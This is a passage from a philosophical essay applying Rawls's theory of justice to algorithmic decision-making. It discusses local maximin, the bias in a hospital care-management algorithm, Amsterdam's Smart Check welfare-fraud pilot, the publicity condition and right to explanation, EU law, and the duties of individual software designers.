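Maximin selects (2, 2) in each program, because a lowest share of 2 is better than a lowest share of 1. Everyone then gets 4 in total. If both programs took the option that maximin rejects, everyone would get 6.

Neither team can fix this alone. If X's designers switch and Y's do not, A's total falls to 3. So even designers who cared only about the overall result would stay at (2, 2) unless they knew that the other team would switch too. A legislature that controls both programs can choose the last row.

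Other ideas of fairness have a similar problem. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) show that two unfair distributions can be fair when combined, and that two fair ones can be unfair when combined. For instance, if a city tosses a coin to decide which of two families gets each of two apartments, both tosses are fair, but half the time one family gets both.

The example with A and B works because we can add one subsidy to another. We cannot add a cheap loan to an unlawful police stop, and Rawls's ranking of his principles forbids using the loan to compensate for the stop. The same people must also use both programs, since a member of A who is not eligible for Y would end up with 1 instead of 6. The argument against maximin is therefore strongest for programs that pay money, or something like it, to the same people.

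It also matters whether the same people lose each time. Suppose each of ten systems can either give everyone 2, or give 3 to nine-tenths of people and 1 to the rest. Maximin requires the first option in every system, so everyone ends up with 20. If all ten systems take the second option and their bad results are independent, only about 15 people in 100,000 end up with less than 20, and the worst-off tenth get about 24.3 on average. But if the same tenth of people get the bad result every time, as can happen when employers share hiring software, those people end up with 10. An engineer working on one of the systems cannot tell whether the other nine give the bad result to the same people.

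A rule based only on the single worst-off person would reject the second option even when the results are independent, because someone could lose ten times in a row. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls did not intend such a rule. He gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off. By that standard, 24.3 is better than 20.

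*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, agrees that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair, and supports this with examples and simulations. It suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more to reduce inequality. A basic income would reach people whom no fairness measure covers, such as those too poor to appear in a bank's loan records. But the bank would still have to choose a threshold for approving loans, so the response is more useful to reformers deciding where to focus their effort than to the bank's data scientist.

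### When maximin in one system helps

Franke's argument shows that local maximin can fail, but it may still usually work. In the example, it failed because A did worst in one program and B did worst in the other. If A had come last under every option in both programs, each team would have raised the lowest total by raising A's share. In general, when the same group is worst off everywhere and each group's total is the sum of its shares, the best choices for each system are also best for all of them together.

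The same people are often disadvantaged across several institutions. Someone with a low income and a bad credit record tends to do badly with lenders, landlords and employers. Local maximin may therefore serve poor people better than the example suggests, provided designers identify the worst off by their place in society rather than by who ranks lowest in their own data.

Local maximin also makes sense when one system controls nearly all of something people need, or when nothing later can make up for a loss. A family evicted in March gets little help from a generous decision by another agency in September.

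The shares do not always simply add up, though. Suppose a housing agency gives its poorest claimants $30 more a month, and a food program counts the $30 as income and cuts their food benefit by $40. The claimants are better off if we count only the housing payment, but overall they lose $10 a month. The housing agency's designers could discover this only by looking at another agency's rules.

### Principles in software and principles in policy

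A Rawlsian could object that none of this counts against the difference principle, because Rawls meant it for a society's institutions working as one scheme. That is correct, and Franke makes much the same point. The objection is a problem for people who build the principle into a single program and call the result Rawlsian.

They might answer that some programs could be large enough to qualify. One example would be a government system that sets everyone's income tax, pays all transfers and adjusts health insurance premiums every month. Nobody could opt out, and the legislature would vote on the system's objective as it now votes on the tax code. It could make the choices in X and Y together and find (6, 6). Using maximin in this system would be much closer to Rawls's intention than using it in a bank's lending model.

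But wages, rents and schools would still be outside the system. If it raised the poorest tenants' income by $50 a month and landlords then raised their rents by $40, the tenants would gain only $10. The legislature would have to find out how tenants were living, since the system's figures would show a gain of $50.

Most agencies have far less control than this, and they can protect people like Ana either through their software or through the rules around it. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly flags 300 claimants a year, and each goes eight weeks without payments while an official checks the claim. Together they miss 2,400 weeks of payments. A model that made half as many mistakes would reduce this to 1,200, while a rule that payments continue during a check would reduce it to zero without any change to the software.

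Under the rule, the agency would have to recover money from people who turned out not to qualify, and 300 people would still face a pointless check, so the better model would still be needed. But an engineer can change only what the software predicts, how it weighs the data and where the threshold lies, not what happens to a flagged claimant, how many officials the agency employs or how much the benefit pays.

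G. A. Cohen remarked that no set of rules can ensure that people who pursue their own interests within it always serve the worst off. Suppose a law requires banks to publish their error rate for the group they serve worst. One bank's software misjudges 30 of 100 applicants from that group. The bank then starts asking for extra paperwork, which deters 40 people, including 20 whom the software would have misjudged. The software now misjudges 10 of 60, so the published rate falls from 30 percent to about 17 percent, though nobody has received a better decision. If legislators started counting the deterred applicants, the bank could look for another way around the law.

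Cohen concluded that a just society needs both good rules and people who care about the worst off in their daily choices. A Rawlsian can reply that the difference principle requires only the best available scheme, and that a law banks partly evade may still be part of that scheme. This is a reasonable answer for a legislator, but anyone who gives it accepts that the worst off will have less than they could have had.

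### Starting from an unjust society

Rawls worked out his principles for a society in which nearly everyone complies with just rules and circumstances allow just institutions to work. He called this ideal theory. He admitted that injustice and non-compliance were the "pressing and urgent" problems, but he wrote much less about them.

The philosopher Charles Mills, in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), argued that a picture of society that leaves out racism and sexism is a poor guide to ending them. He also suspected that philosophers found the picture natural because most of them had suffered from neither. His complaint also applies to scoring software. Suppose two families earned the same in 1960, but a lender refused one of them a mortgage because of race. The other family bought a house for $10,000. If the house gained 5 percent in value every year, it would be worth about $187,000 after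 sixty years. A bank whose software counts family wealth will score the two families' grandchildren differently, even though it applies the same rule accurately to both.

Tommie Shelby defended Rawls. He argued that if a society achieved fair equality of opportunity, class origins would no longer hold anyone back, however their families came to be poor. The grandchildren of the family without a house would no longer have worse prospects, so the principle would remove much of the disadvantage left by past racism. Shelby also thought we need an ideal of justice to tell which differences between groups are unjust.

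Mills answered that equal opportunity from now on does not compensate anyone for past wrongs, and that Rawls had designed the principle for a society without a racist history. Shelby treats compensation as a separate question that needs its own principles. Shelby seems right that reformers need a standard. But the bank's data scientist also needs the history that Mills wanted philosophers to study. She cannot learn from the standard whether a family is poor because it saved little or because a lender once turned it away.

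An unjust starting point also affects what counts as a gain. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measured the benefits of inequality against equal division, not against what people currently have in a society where luck has already made property very unequal. Suppose one group has 80 and another has 20, and a new lending system raises these to 90 and 22. Both groups gain, but an equal division of the original total would have given each 50. The new system may still be worth adopting if nobody can offer a better one, but its designers can't claim to have satisfied the difference principle by showing that every group is better off than before.

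Maximin also doesn't take into account which groups the worst-off people belong to. Hertweck and colleagues suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5 percent. If groups A and B have 100 members each, the worst-off 5 percent are ten people. Suppose that in the first distribution, five of the ten come from each group and all ten have 1 unit. In the second, eight come from A and two from B, and all ten have 3 units. The first distribution does better on the group check, but the second does better under maximin. A Rawlsian has good reason to choose the second, and then to find out why eight of the ten come from A.

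Fairness methods in computer science often skip that last step. In 2020, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued that most of these methods are ideal theory on a small scale. A designer picks a pattern that would hold in a just world, such as equal admission rates for two groups, measures how far the software departs from it, and trains the software to close the gap. She may do this without asking how the gap arose, who is responsible for it, or what will happen after it closes.

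Suppose a university admits 40 percent of applicants from one group and 30 percent from another. Whether raising the second group's scores fully remedies the gap depends on its cause. If essay readers marked the group down unfairly, raising its scores fully corrects the mistake. If the group went to worse schools, raising its scores admits students who may need extra teaching and does nothing for children still at those schools. If the group's best students no longer bother to apply, raising scores is not enough, and the university should go out and recruit them.

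### Changing what a health-care algorithm predicts

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found how a gap arose in the American hospital algorithm that treated low spending as low need. The algorithm chose patients for a care management program, which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

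The software did not use race, and it predicted the coming year's costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, for example, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic, discrimination by doctors and a long-standing distrust of medicine.

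Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect by simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

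| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. That share was still well below the simulation's 46.5 percent, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while the model had to predict them.

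The company that made the software repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled people at random from among those with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health. The doctors' final decision was a weak safeguard here, perhaps because they started from the scores they were meant to correct.

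Later work has sought ways to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased target in the same setting from the records of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies the choice of inputs as well as the choice of target in the same case.

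The repair worked because the program had a clear purpose, helping people with complex illnesses, and hospital records contained a better measure of illness than cost. But chronic conditions enter those records only if someone diagnoses them, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The new target moved existing places toward sicker people, which made that one program more just. It didn't add places or make it easier for patients to get to the clinic.

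### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city developed it. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the software would flag fewer people and find more errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

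The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. In 2022 the city tested it on recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for this first model, and the table shows them for 1,000 applicants in each group.

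| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags were more likely to be correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. But among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to get one. The city wanted groups to share the burden of needless investigations equally, so it chose to equalize the proportion of all the applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. This proportion was about 30 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and almost twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for people with Western ones.

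The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose past investigators had marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. A designer can give each marked non-Western case a weight of 0.875 and each unmarked one about 1.19. For Western applicants, the weights are about 1.17 for marked cases and 0.86 for unmarked ones. In the weighted data, 52.5 percent of each group is marked, so the model no longer learns to rate one group as more suspect. The designer can do this without knowing whether the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, confusing forms or real differences in people's applications, and without finding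 out which of the 60 cases investigators had misjudged.

In tests, reweighting nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. It also widened the gap between groups in how often a flag was wrong. The city had never checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against groups such as migrant women in particular neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

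From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and flagged applicants now faced investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be.

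Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. In the training data, more than half of the cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people on welfare. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common problem cases are. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of problem cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications are problem cases, it flags 500, and 80 percent of those flags are correct. If only 7 percent are problem cases, it flags 242, and 23 percent are correct.

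A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged about one man in ten, a gap of 22 percent would mean that it wrongly flagged roughly 98 women and 80 men. A gap that large in either direction would arise about 15 percent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged one man in five, chance would be a much less likely explanation for the same percentage gap. Either way, the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate.

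The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. According to the Pulitzer Center, applications then went back to caseworkers, whom the city's tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city held the software to a standard that its caseworkers did not meet, and it has postponed its promised report on their biases several times.

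An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the start. The council persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. This opposition should not have been a surprise, because a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that people who do not receive benefits consistently overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers pay them to guess accurately.

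The council's members wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the demand that recipients document every change in their lives. Reweighting could not have done either. A city spokesperson said that Amsterdam had already softened its treatment of honest mistakes as far as it could, but that national law "obliges municipalities to punish". Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher on fairness in machine learning, makes a similar point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She would rather address the causes of discrimination than optimize a model afterwards, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it.

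De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a program would also make mistakes, possibly more about some groups than others. But someone it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter, while someone Smart Check wrongly picked out might have to hand over bank statements and wait for money to live on.

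## Public justification, explanation and appeal

Under Rawls's publicity condition, citizens must be able to know the principles their institutions work on, and to accept them for reasons that do not depend on one group's private outlook. Amsterdam's welfare recipients could object to Smart Check because the city told them what the program was for and which characteristics it used. Ana does not know the purpose of the score that stopped her benefit or which characteristics it used.

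### The publicity condition

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls made publicity one of the formal conditions that any principle of justice must meet. People in the original position choose principles assuming that everyone will know them, and will know that others know them too. This condition requires more than principles that everyone could follow, because people might all follow a principle without openly acknowledging it.

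Publicity excludes rules that work only while people are ignorant of them. Suppose an agency saves money by underpaying anyone who doesn't complain by $40 a month. Once claimants find out, they all complain and the savings disappear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, Rawls also requires that people be able to work out what the rules demand of them and tell whether others generally comply. This is one reason he compared people's primary goods rather than their happiness, which nobody can measure accurately enough for such checks.

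People must also be able to accept the principles. Rawls used "public reason" to describe arguments that citizens can reasonably expect one another to accept despite their different religions and philosophies. A government minister who defended a benefit cut as fair to people in low-paid work would be giving a public reason, even if she was wrong, but she would not be giving one if she appealed to her church's teaching that poverty improves the soul. Rawls allowed common sense and uncontroversial science as evidence, and wanted citizens to be able to see that political arguments were sound. A fraud model that nobody outside the agency can examine does not meet that standard, even if it is accurate.

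Rawls required public justification for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, but not for every other law, such as those on national parks. He also let firms and churches reason from their own aims. But he counted a social minimum that covers people's basic needs as a constitutional essential, so the rules for stopping someone's benefit are a strong candidate for public justification, stronger than a bank's rules for car loans.

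### What publicity requires of a benefits score

Gabriel extends the condition from principles to software. He argues that private goals alone can't justify using AI in such settings. He also argues that the people who develop and deploy it have a duty to test it first and to explain its performance in nontechnical terms. For a benefits agency, this suggests five requirements. Software can help meet each one, but it isn't enough by itself.

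| Requirement | What software can supply | What needs an institution |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | A record of the target it predicts | A body with the authority to choose that target and defend it in public |
| Disclosed criteria | A list of the data it uses and their effect on the score | A decision about what to publish |
| Tests before use | Error rates for different groups | Someone who can cancel the launch |
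| Reasons for each decision | The factors that raised a person's score | An official who judges whether those factors justify the decision |
| A way to contest it | A log of the data and the score | A hearing, and the power to restore payments |

Suppose the agency's score adds 30 points for a missing employer's form, 20 for irregular pay and 15 for a recent change of address, and the agency stops payments at 60. All three apply to Ana, so she scores 65. She can't tell what to dispute from a letter that only calls her "high risk", but if the letter lists the three factors, she can prove that she sent the form in March and bring her score down to 35.

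Correcting Ana's fraud score doesn't by itself restore her payments. An official must have the authority to accept her evidence, restart the payments and pay her for the weeks she missed. She also needs a way to challenge the rule itself, because an official who can only correct her data can't consider her argument that irregular pay is a poor sign of fraud.

Giving reasons is a weak safeguard when the reasons come from statistics. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* warns that data analysis can make almost any characteristic look relevant. An agency could therefore give every claimant a reason and still place an unfair burden on some groups.

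### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases her case for explanations on what people need in order to look after their own interests. On her approach, whether the bank owes Ana an explanation doesn't depend on whether it belongs to the basic structure. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. It led to firings, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why. A math teacher, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it was unable to explain.

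The argument of Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, runs as follows:

1. People have a right against decision-makers if it protects an important, widely shared interest from a real threat, if nothing else protects that interest as well, and if the cost is tolerable for everyone.
2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their case to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected.
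3. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods.
4. Opaque software threatens the interest, as do complicated bureaucratic rules.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
6. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
7. People in such institutions therefore have a right to explanation.

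Vredenburgh supports the fifth step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what a "red" score might mean. Vredenburgh concludes that applicants need to know why the employer thinks the test is appropriate.

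The example is arguably better evidence that people need lawyers, since Behm's father managed without an explanation. But Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes such help. Decision-makers would have to describe their rules in general terms, without reconstructing every detail of a decision, and people would have free access to experts who could interpret the rules. Benefit caseworkers used to give this help in Indiana, where a claimant could call one to find out which signature was missing. After the state automated the process, a state senator complained that people no longer had anyone to call.

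Vredenburgh also says that an explanation is no use without an appeals process. Under Robodebt, the government kept averaging people's income after tribunal members had rejected the method, so even an appeal may not be enough.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no moral right to most kinds of explanation. It argues against a right to have particular bureaucratic decisions explained, and against basing a right to explanation on public reason. Even if it is correct, a legislature could still have good reasons to create a legal right, as it does with many useful protections that nobody has a prior moral claim to.

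### When people reject the explanation

Ana might fully understand the bank's explanation and still think it a bad one. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whose work Gabriel cites, asks whose standards should then prevail. Explaining is a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but letting the applicant's standards always prevail would allow someone who distrusts all statistics to block an accurate and fair decision.

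Binns answers that the bank should have to justify its system by moral and factual standards that all reasonable people could accept. Applicants' complaints must meet the same standards. A man who used to find apartments easily because landlords favored his religion has no valid complaint if a fairer program ends his advantage. Binns also thinks public reason could help settle disputes about evidence, such as whether insurers may charge women less because they tend to drive more safely, even though being a woman does not cause safe driving.

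Public reason excludes some justifications but often leaves more than one. Reasonable people could accept either ProPublica's or Northpointe's measure of fairness for COMPAS, and the software generally can't satisfy both, so it matters that whoever chooses between them has the authority to do so and gives reasons in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider objection that people disagree about justice too, and it is hard to explain why only disagreements about religion and the good life should disqualify a reason. This problem is serious for a theory of the constitution but less so for a benefits agency, because the legislature has already decided who is entitled to what, and the agency can justify its score by how well the score serves that law.

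### Whether prediction can treat people as free

In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) doubts that better explanations would be enough. On Rawls's view, justice requires treating people as free. This means recognizing that they can form and revise their own idea of a good life, and that they are "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", people whose demands on institutions carry weight in their own right. Schultz imagines a court that denies bail because software estimates a 75 percent chance that the defendant will flee. He argues that treating people as predictable in this way is incompatible with treating them as free.

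Schultz's argument that prediction denies people's freedom goes too far if it is meant to cover all prediction. A woman who lends her sister money because she expects to get it back is making a prediction, and she isn't denying her sister's freedom. Schultz adds that algorithms have no minds and so can't think of anyone as free, but this doesn't show that using them is unjust. A court can treat people justly while using a paper form, which has no mind either.

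Human rules generalize too. A law that sets the driving age at 17 excludes every 16-year-old, including the careful ones. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that fines every speeding driver the same amount, even one rushing to a sick relative in the hospital. A strict official applying the same rule would impose the same fine. Such rules still differ from a risk score, because the 16-year-old knows when she will qualify and the driver could have slowed down. A defendant whom the court detains because people with similar records fled may have had no comparable way to avoid detention.

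Schultz's argument is more convincing if it is about answering people's claims. Suppose the defendant says he missed an earlier hearing because he was in the hospital. His score stays at 75 percent unless someone has provided a way to enter that fact. A judge can ask for a letter from the hospital, decide it changes the case, and release him. This is a good reason to guarantee a hearing before someone who can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that the judge should never see a prediction.

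Schultz considers a similar reply. He accepts that a decision might be fair if a person can give reasons for it that don't depend on the score. If the score is the only reason, he thinks the person's involvement is just for show.

It can be hard to tell whether an official stopped a payment because of the evidence or because of the system's flag, since an official who sees a flag can search the file until he finds something to support it. The agency could check by hiding the flag in some cases. Suppose officials stop payments in 95 of 100 flagged cases when they see the flag, and in 55 of 100 similar cases when they don't. About 40 of the 95 decisions then depend on the flag, whatever reasons the officials wrote down.

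### Gaming, trade secrets and complexity

Disclosure helps cheats as well as honest claimants. If the agency announces that a change of address adds 15 points to the score, people with something to hide may stop reporting their moves. How much this matters depends on the criterion. Claimants can't easily alter wage records that come from an employer, and if sending a form on time lowers the score, the agency should welcome the change in behaviour. The agency can also check some files at random, so that nobody can be sure of escaping.

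Publicity allows some secrets. The police can hide the date of a raid while telling the public that they hide such dates. Similarly, the agency could announce that it withholds the exact number of points for each factor, give its reasons and let an independent auditor inspect the points. Hiding the whole method, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, is much harder to justify.

Public agencies often refuse access to official documents on the ground that they contain trade secrets. This is a weak excuse, because an agency could have made disclosure a condition of the contract when it bought the software. A private lender has a better case, since a rival could copy a model that was expensive to build. But the lender can still tell a rejected applicant why it refused her without revealing the full formula.

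Some models are too complex for anyone to explain fully. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* reports Lazar's view that governing with opaque systems may make publicity impossible. Engineers can build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and use it to explain decisions. But if the two agree in 90 of 100 cases, people in the other ten may get a false explanation. That seems too many when the decision stops someone's income, so the agency should use a model it can explain, even if it finds slightly less fraud. Vredenburgh would also forbid opaque procedures that impose serious harms or decide entitlements when people have no chance to learn how to comply.

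### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this creates a right to explanation. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have largely settled the matter.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA declined to say how much weight it gave each factor. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that involve no real human judgment, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, lenders and scoring companies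 could have avoided the rules by dividing the work between them.

In February 2025 the court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

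The GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions and ask for a person to intervene, but an agency may escape these rules if an official genuinely makes the decision. The EU's AI Act reaches further because it classes many systems used in public benefits, credit and hiring as high-risk, even when a person makes the final decision. Their makers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. The Act also provides for people to receive an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

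Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. For now, a European in Ana's position must rely mainly on data protection law and her own country's rules for official decisions. She can demand an explanation of an automated refusal and contest it, but the GDPR doesn't require the agency to publish the tests it ran before using the software.

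## What individual designers owe

Ana can't make the agency publish its tests of the fraud software, but the engineer who ran them has seen the results. Suppose this engineer, Ruth, works for the company building the software, which launches in a month. Her tests suggest that it will wrongly flag about 300 claimants a year, and she knows that the agency plans to stop payments for eight weeks while officials check each case. Nobody has asked her opinion of that plan. Rawls's two principles apply to institutions, so they don't settle what she should do, but he had separate principles for individuals.

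### The natural duty of justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished obligations, which people take on voluntarily, from natural duties, which they have regardless of what they have agreed to. A designer has an obligation to do her job because she accepted it. She also has a natural duty not to be cruel, even if she never promised not to be.

Rawls thought the most important of these duties, for a theory of justice, was the natural duty of justice. It requires people to comply with the just institutions that apply to them and do their share in them. It also requires them to help create just arrangements that don't yet exist, as long as the burden on them is not too great.

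Rawls argued that people in the original position would choose a natural duty to support just institutions because it keeps those institutions stable. Anyone may be tempted to dodge taxes while others pay, and even honest people may stop paying if they suspect others have. If the duty depended on consent, citizens would also wonder who had consented. Rawls considered letting individuals follow utilitarianism while institutions followed his two principles, but the standards would clash, because a legislator would have to support both the most just bill and the bill that produced the most satisfaction.

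The natural duty of justice takes priority over a job description. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Natural duty of justice*, explain that the tasks attached to a position don't necessarily have moral force, because the position itself may be indefensible. Rawls also held that an agreement to serve a clearly unjust institution isn't binding. Ruth's contract therefore gives her a moral reason to do good work for a decent agency, but a contract to help a dictatorship find dissidents would give her none.

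In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls limits the duty to further just arrangements, but he words the limit differently in two places. In section 19, people have the duty when they can fulfill it "without too much cost", and in section 51 when they can do so "with little cost". Under either wording, a designer would have to send a two-page memo about an unjust system to the agency using it, but would not have to give up the salary that supports her children. If she would lose a promotion by speaking up, she might have a duty to do it under the first wording but not under the second.

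The limit applies only to creating new arrangements, and Ruth also has a natural duty not to harm people. Rawls thought it plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, though he admitted he had no general rule for ranking conflicting duties. If her software will take money from people who are entitled to it, the expense of refusing doesn't by itself excuse her part in this.

Rawls's list also includes a duty of mutual respect, which includes being ready to give people reasons for actions of ours that seriously affect them. Ruth therefore has some reason to make the software record why it flagged each claimant, even if neither the law nor the contract requires it.

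### Duties of deployment

Gabriel extends the natural duty of justice to people who create technology. He argues that this duty plausibly gives groups that build new systems a set of "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not to subvert them. These duties apply whether or not the system belongs to the basic structure. The makers of a video app, for example, could have a duty to withhold a feature that makes it easy to impersonate election officials.

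Gabriel also gives a reason to act at the design stage instead of relying on taxes and benefits to correct the results. Redistribution can replace lost income, but it can't repair all the harm that unfair software does to people's social standing. If the agency treats Ana as a cheat for eight weeks and then apologizes, back pay will restore only the money.

It is less clear who within a group has these duties. Suppose Ruth's sales director promised the agency a launch date, her manager decided how much testing to pay for, and Ruth ran the tests. The company may have a duty to delay the launch, though none of the three can delay it alone. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, addresses her guidelines to organizations, and the first requires developers and deployers to ensure that a system doesn't threaten anyone's basic liberties. That is a reasonable demand on a company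 that can cancel a product. Ruth can't control what the agency does with a score after she delivers it, so her share of the duty has to be more modest. She can test the software, report what she finds and decline some kinds of work.

Duties to support just institutions also give limited guidance when an institution is partly unjust. If it is wrong to stop people's payments on suspicion alone, an engineer who makes the agency run more smoothly may make things worse. Ruth would then have to rely on the second part of Rawls's duty, to help bring about something better.

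### Cohen on incentives and ethos

Rawls let people pursue their own aims within just rules. Cohen (1991) attacked this freedom in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Some defenders of the cut argued that inequality is justified when it makes the worst off better off, and that talented people would produce more under the lower rate, which would benefit the poor. Cohen accepted the principle and, for the sake of argument, the factual claim. He asked why talented people would produce less at 60 percent. If they could work just as hard but would choose not to, their choice is what makes the inequality necessary.

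Suppose an engineer could earn $150,000 at a bank, while a benefits agency normally pays $95,000, and she would enjoy both jobs equally. The agency matches the bank's offer because her work will be worth much more to claimants than the extra $55,000. On the usual reading, the difference principle permits this, since the worst off gain. But if the engineer had accepted $95,000, the agency could have put the $55,000 toward another caseworker, and claimants would have gained more.

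Cohen later presented the argument as a dilemma in the lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*. If talented people reject the difference principle, their society isn't just by Rawls's definition, which requires members of a just society to affirm its principles. If they accept the principle, they can't use it to defend extra pay that is necessary only because they insist on being paid more. Cohen made exceptions for especially unpleasant work and for people who were unable to do the job as well for less pay.

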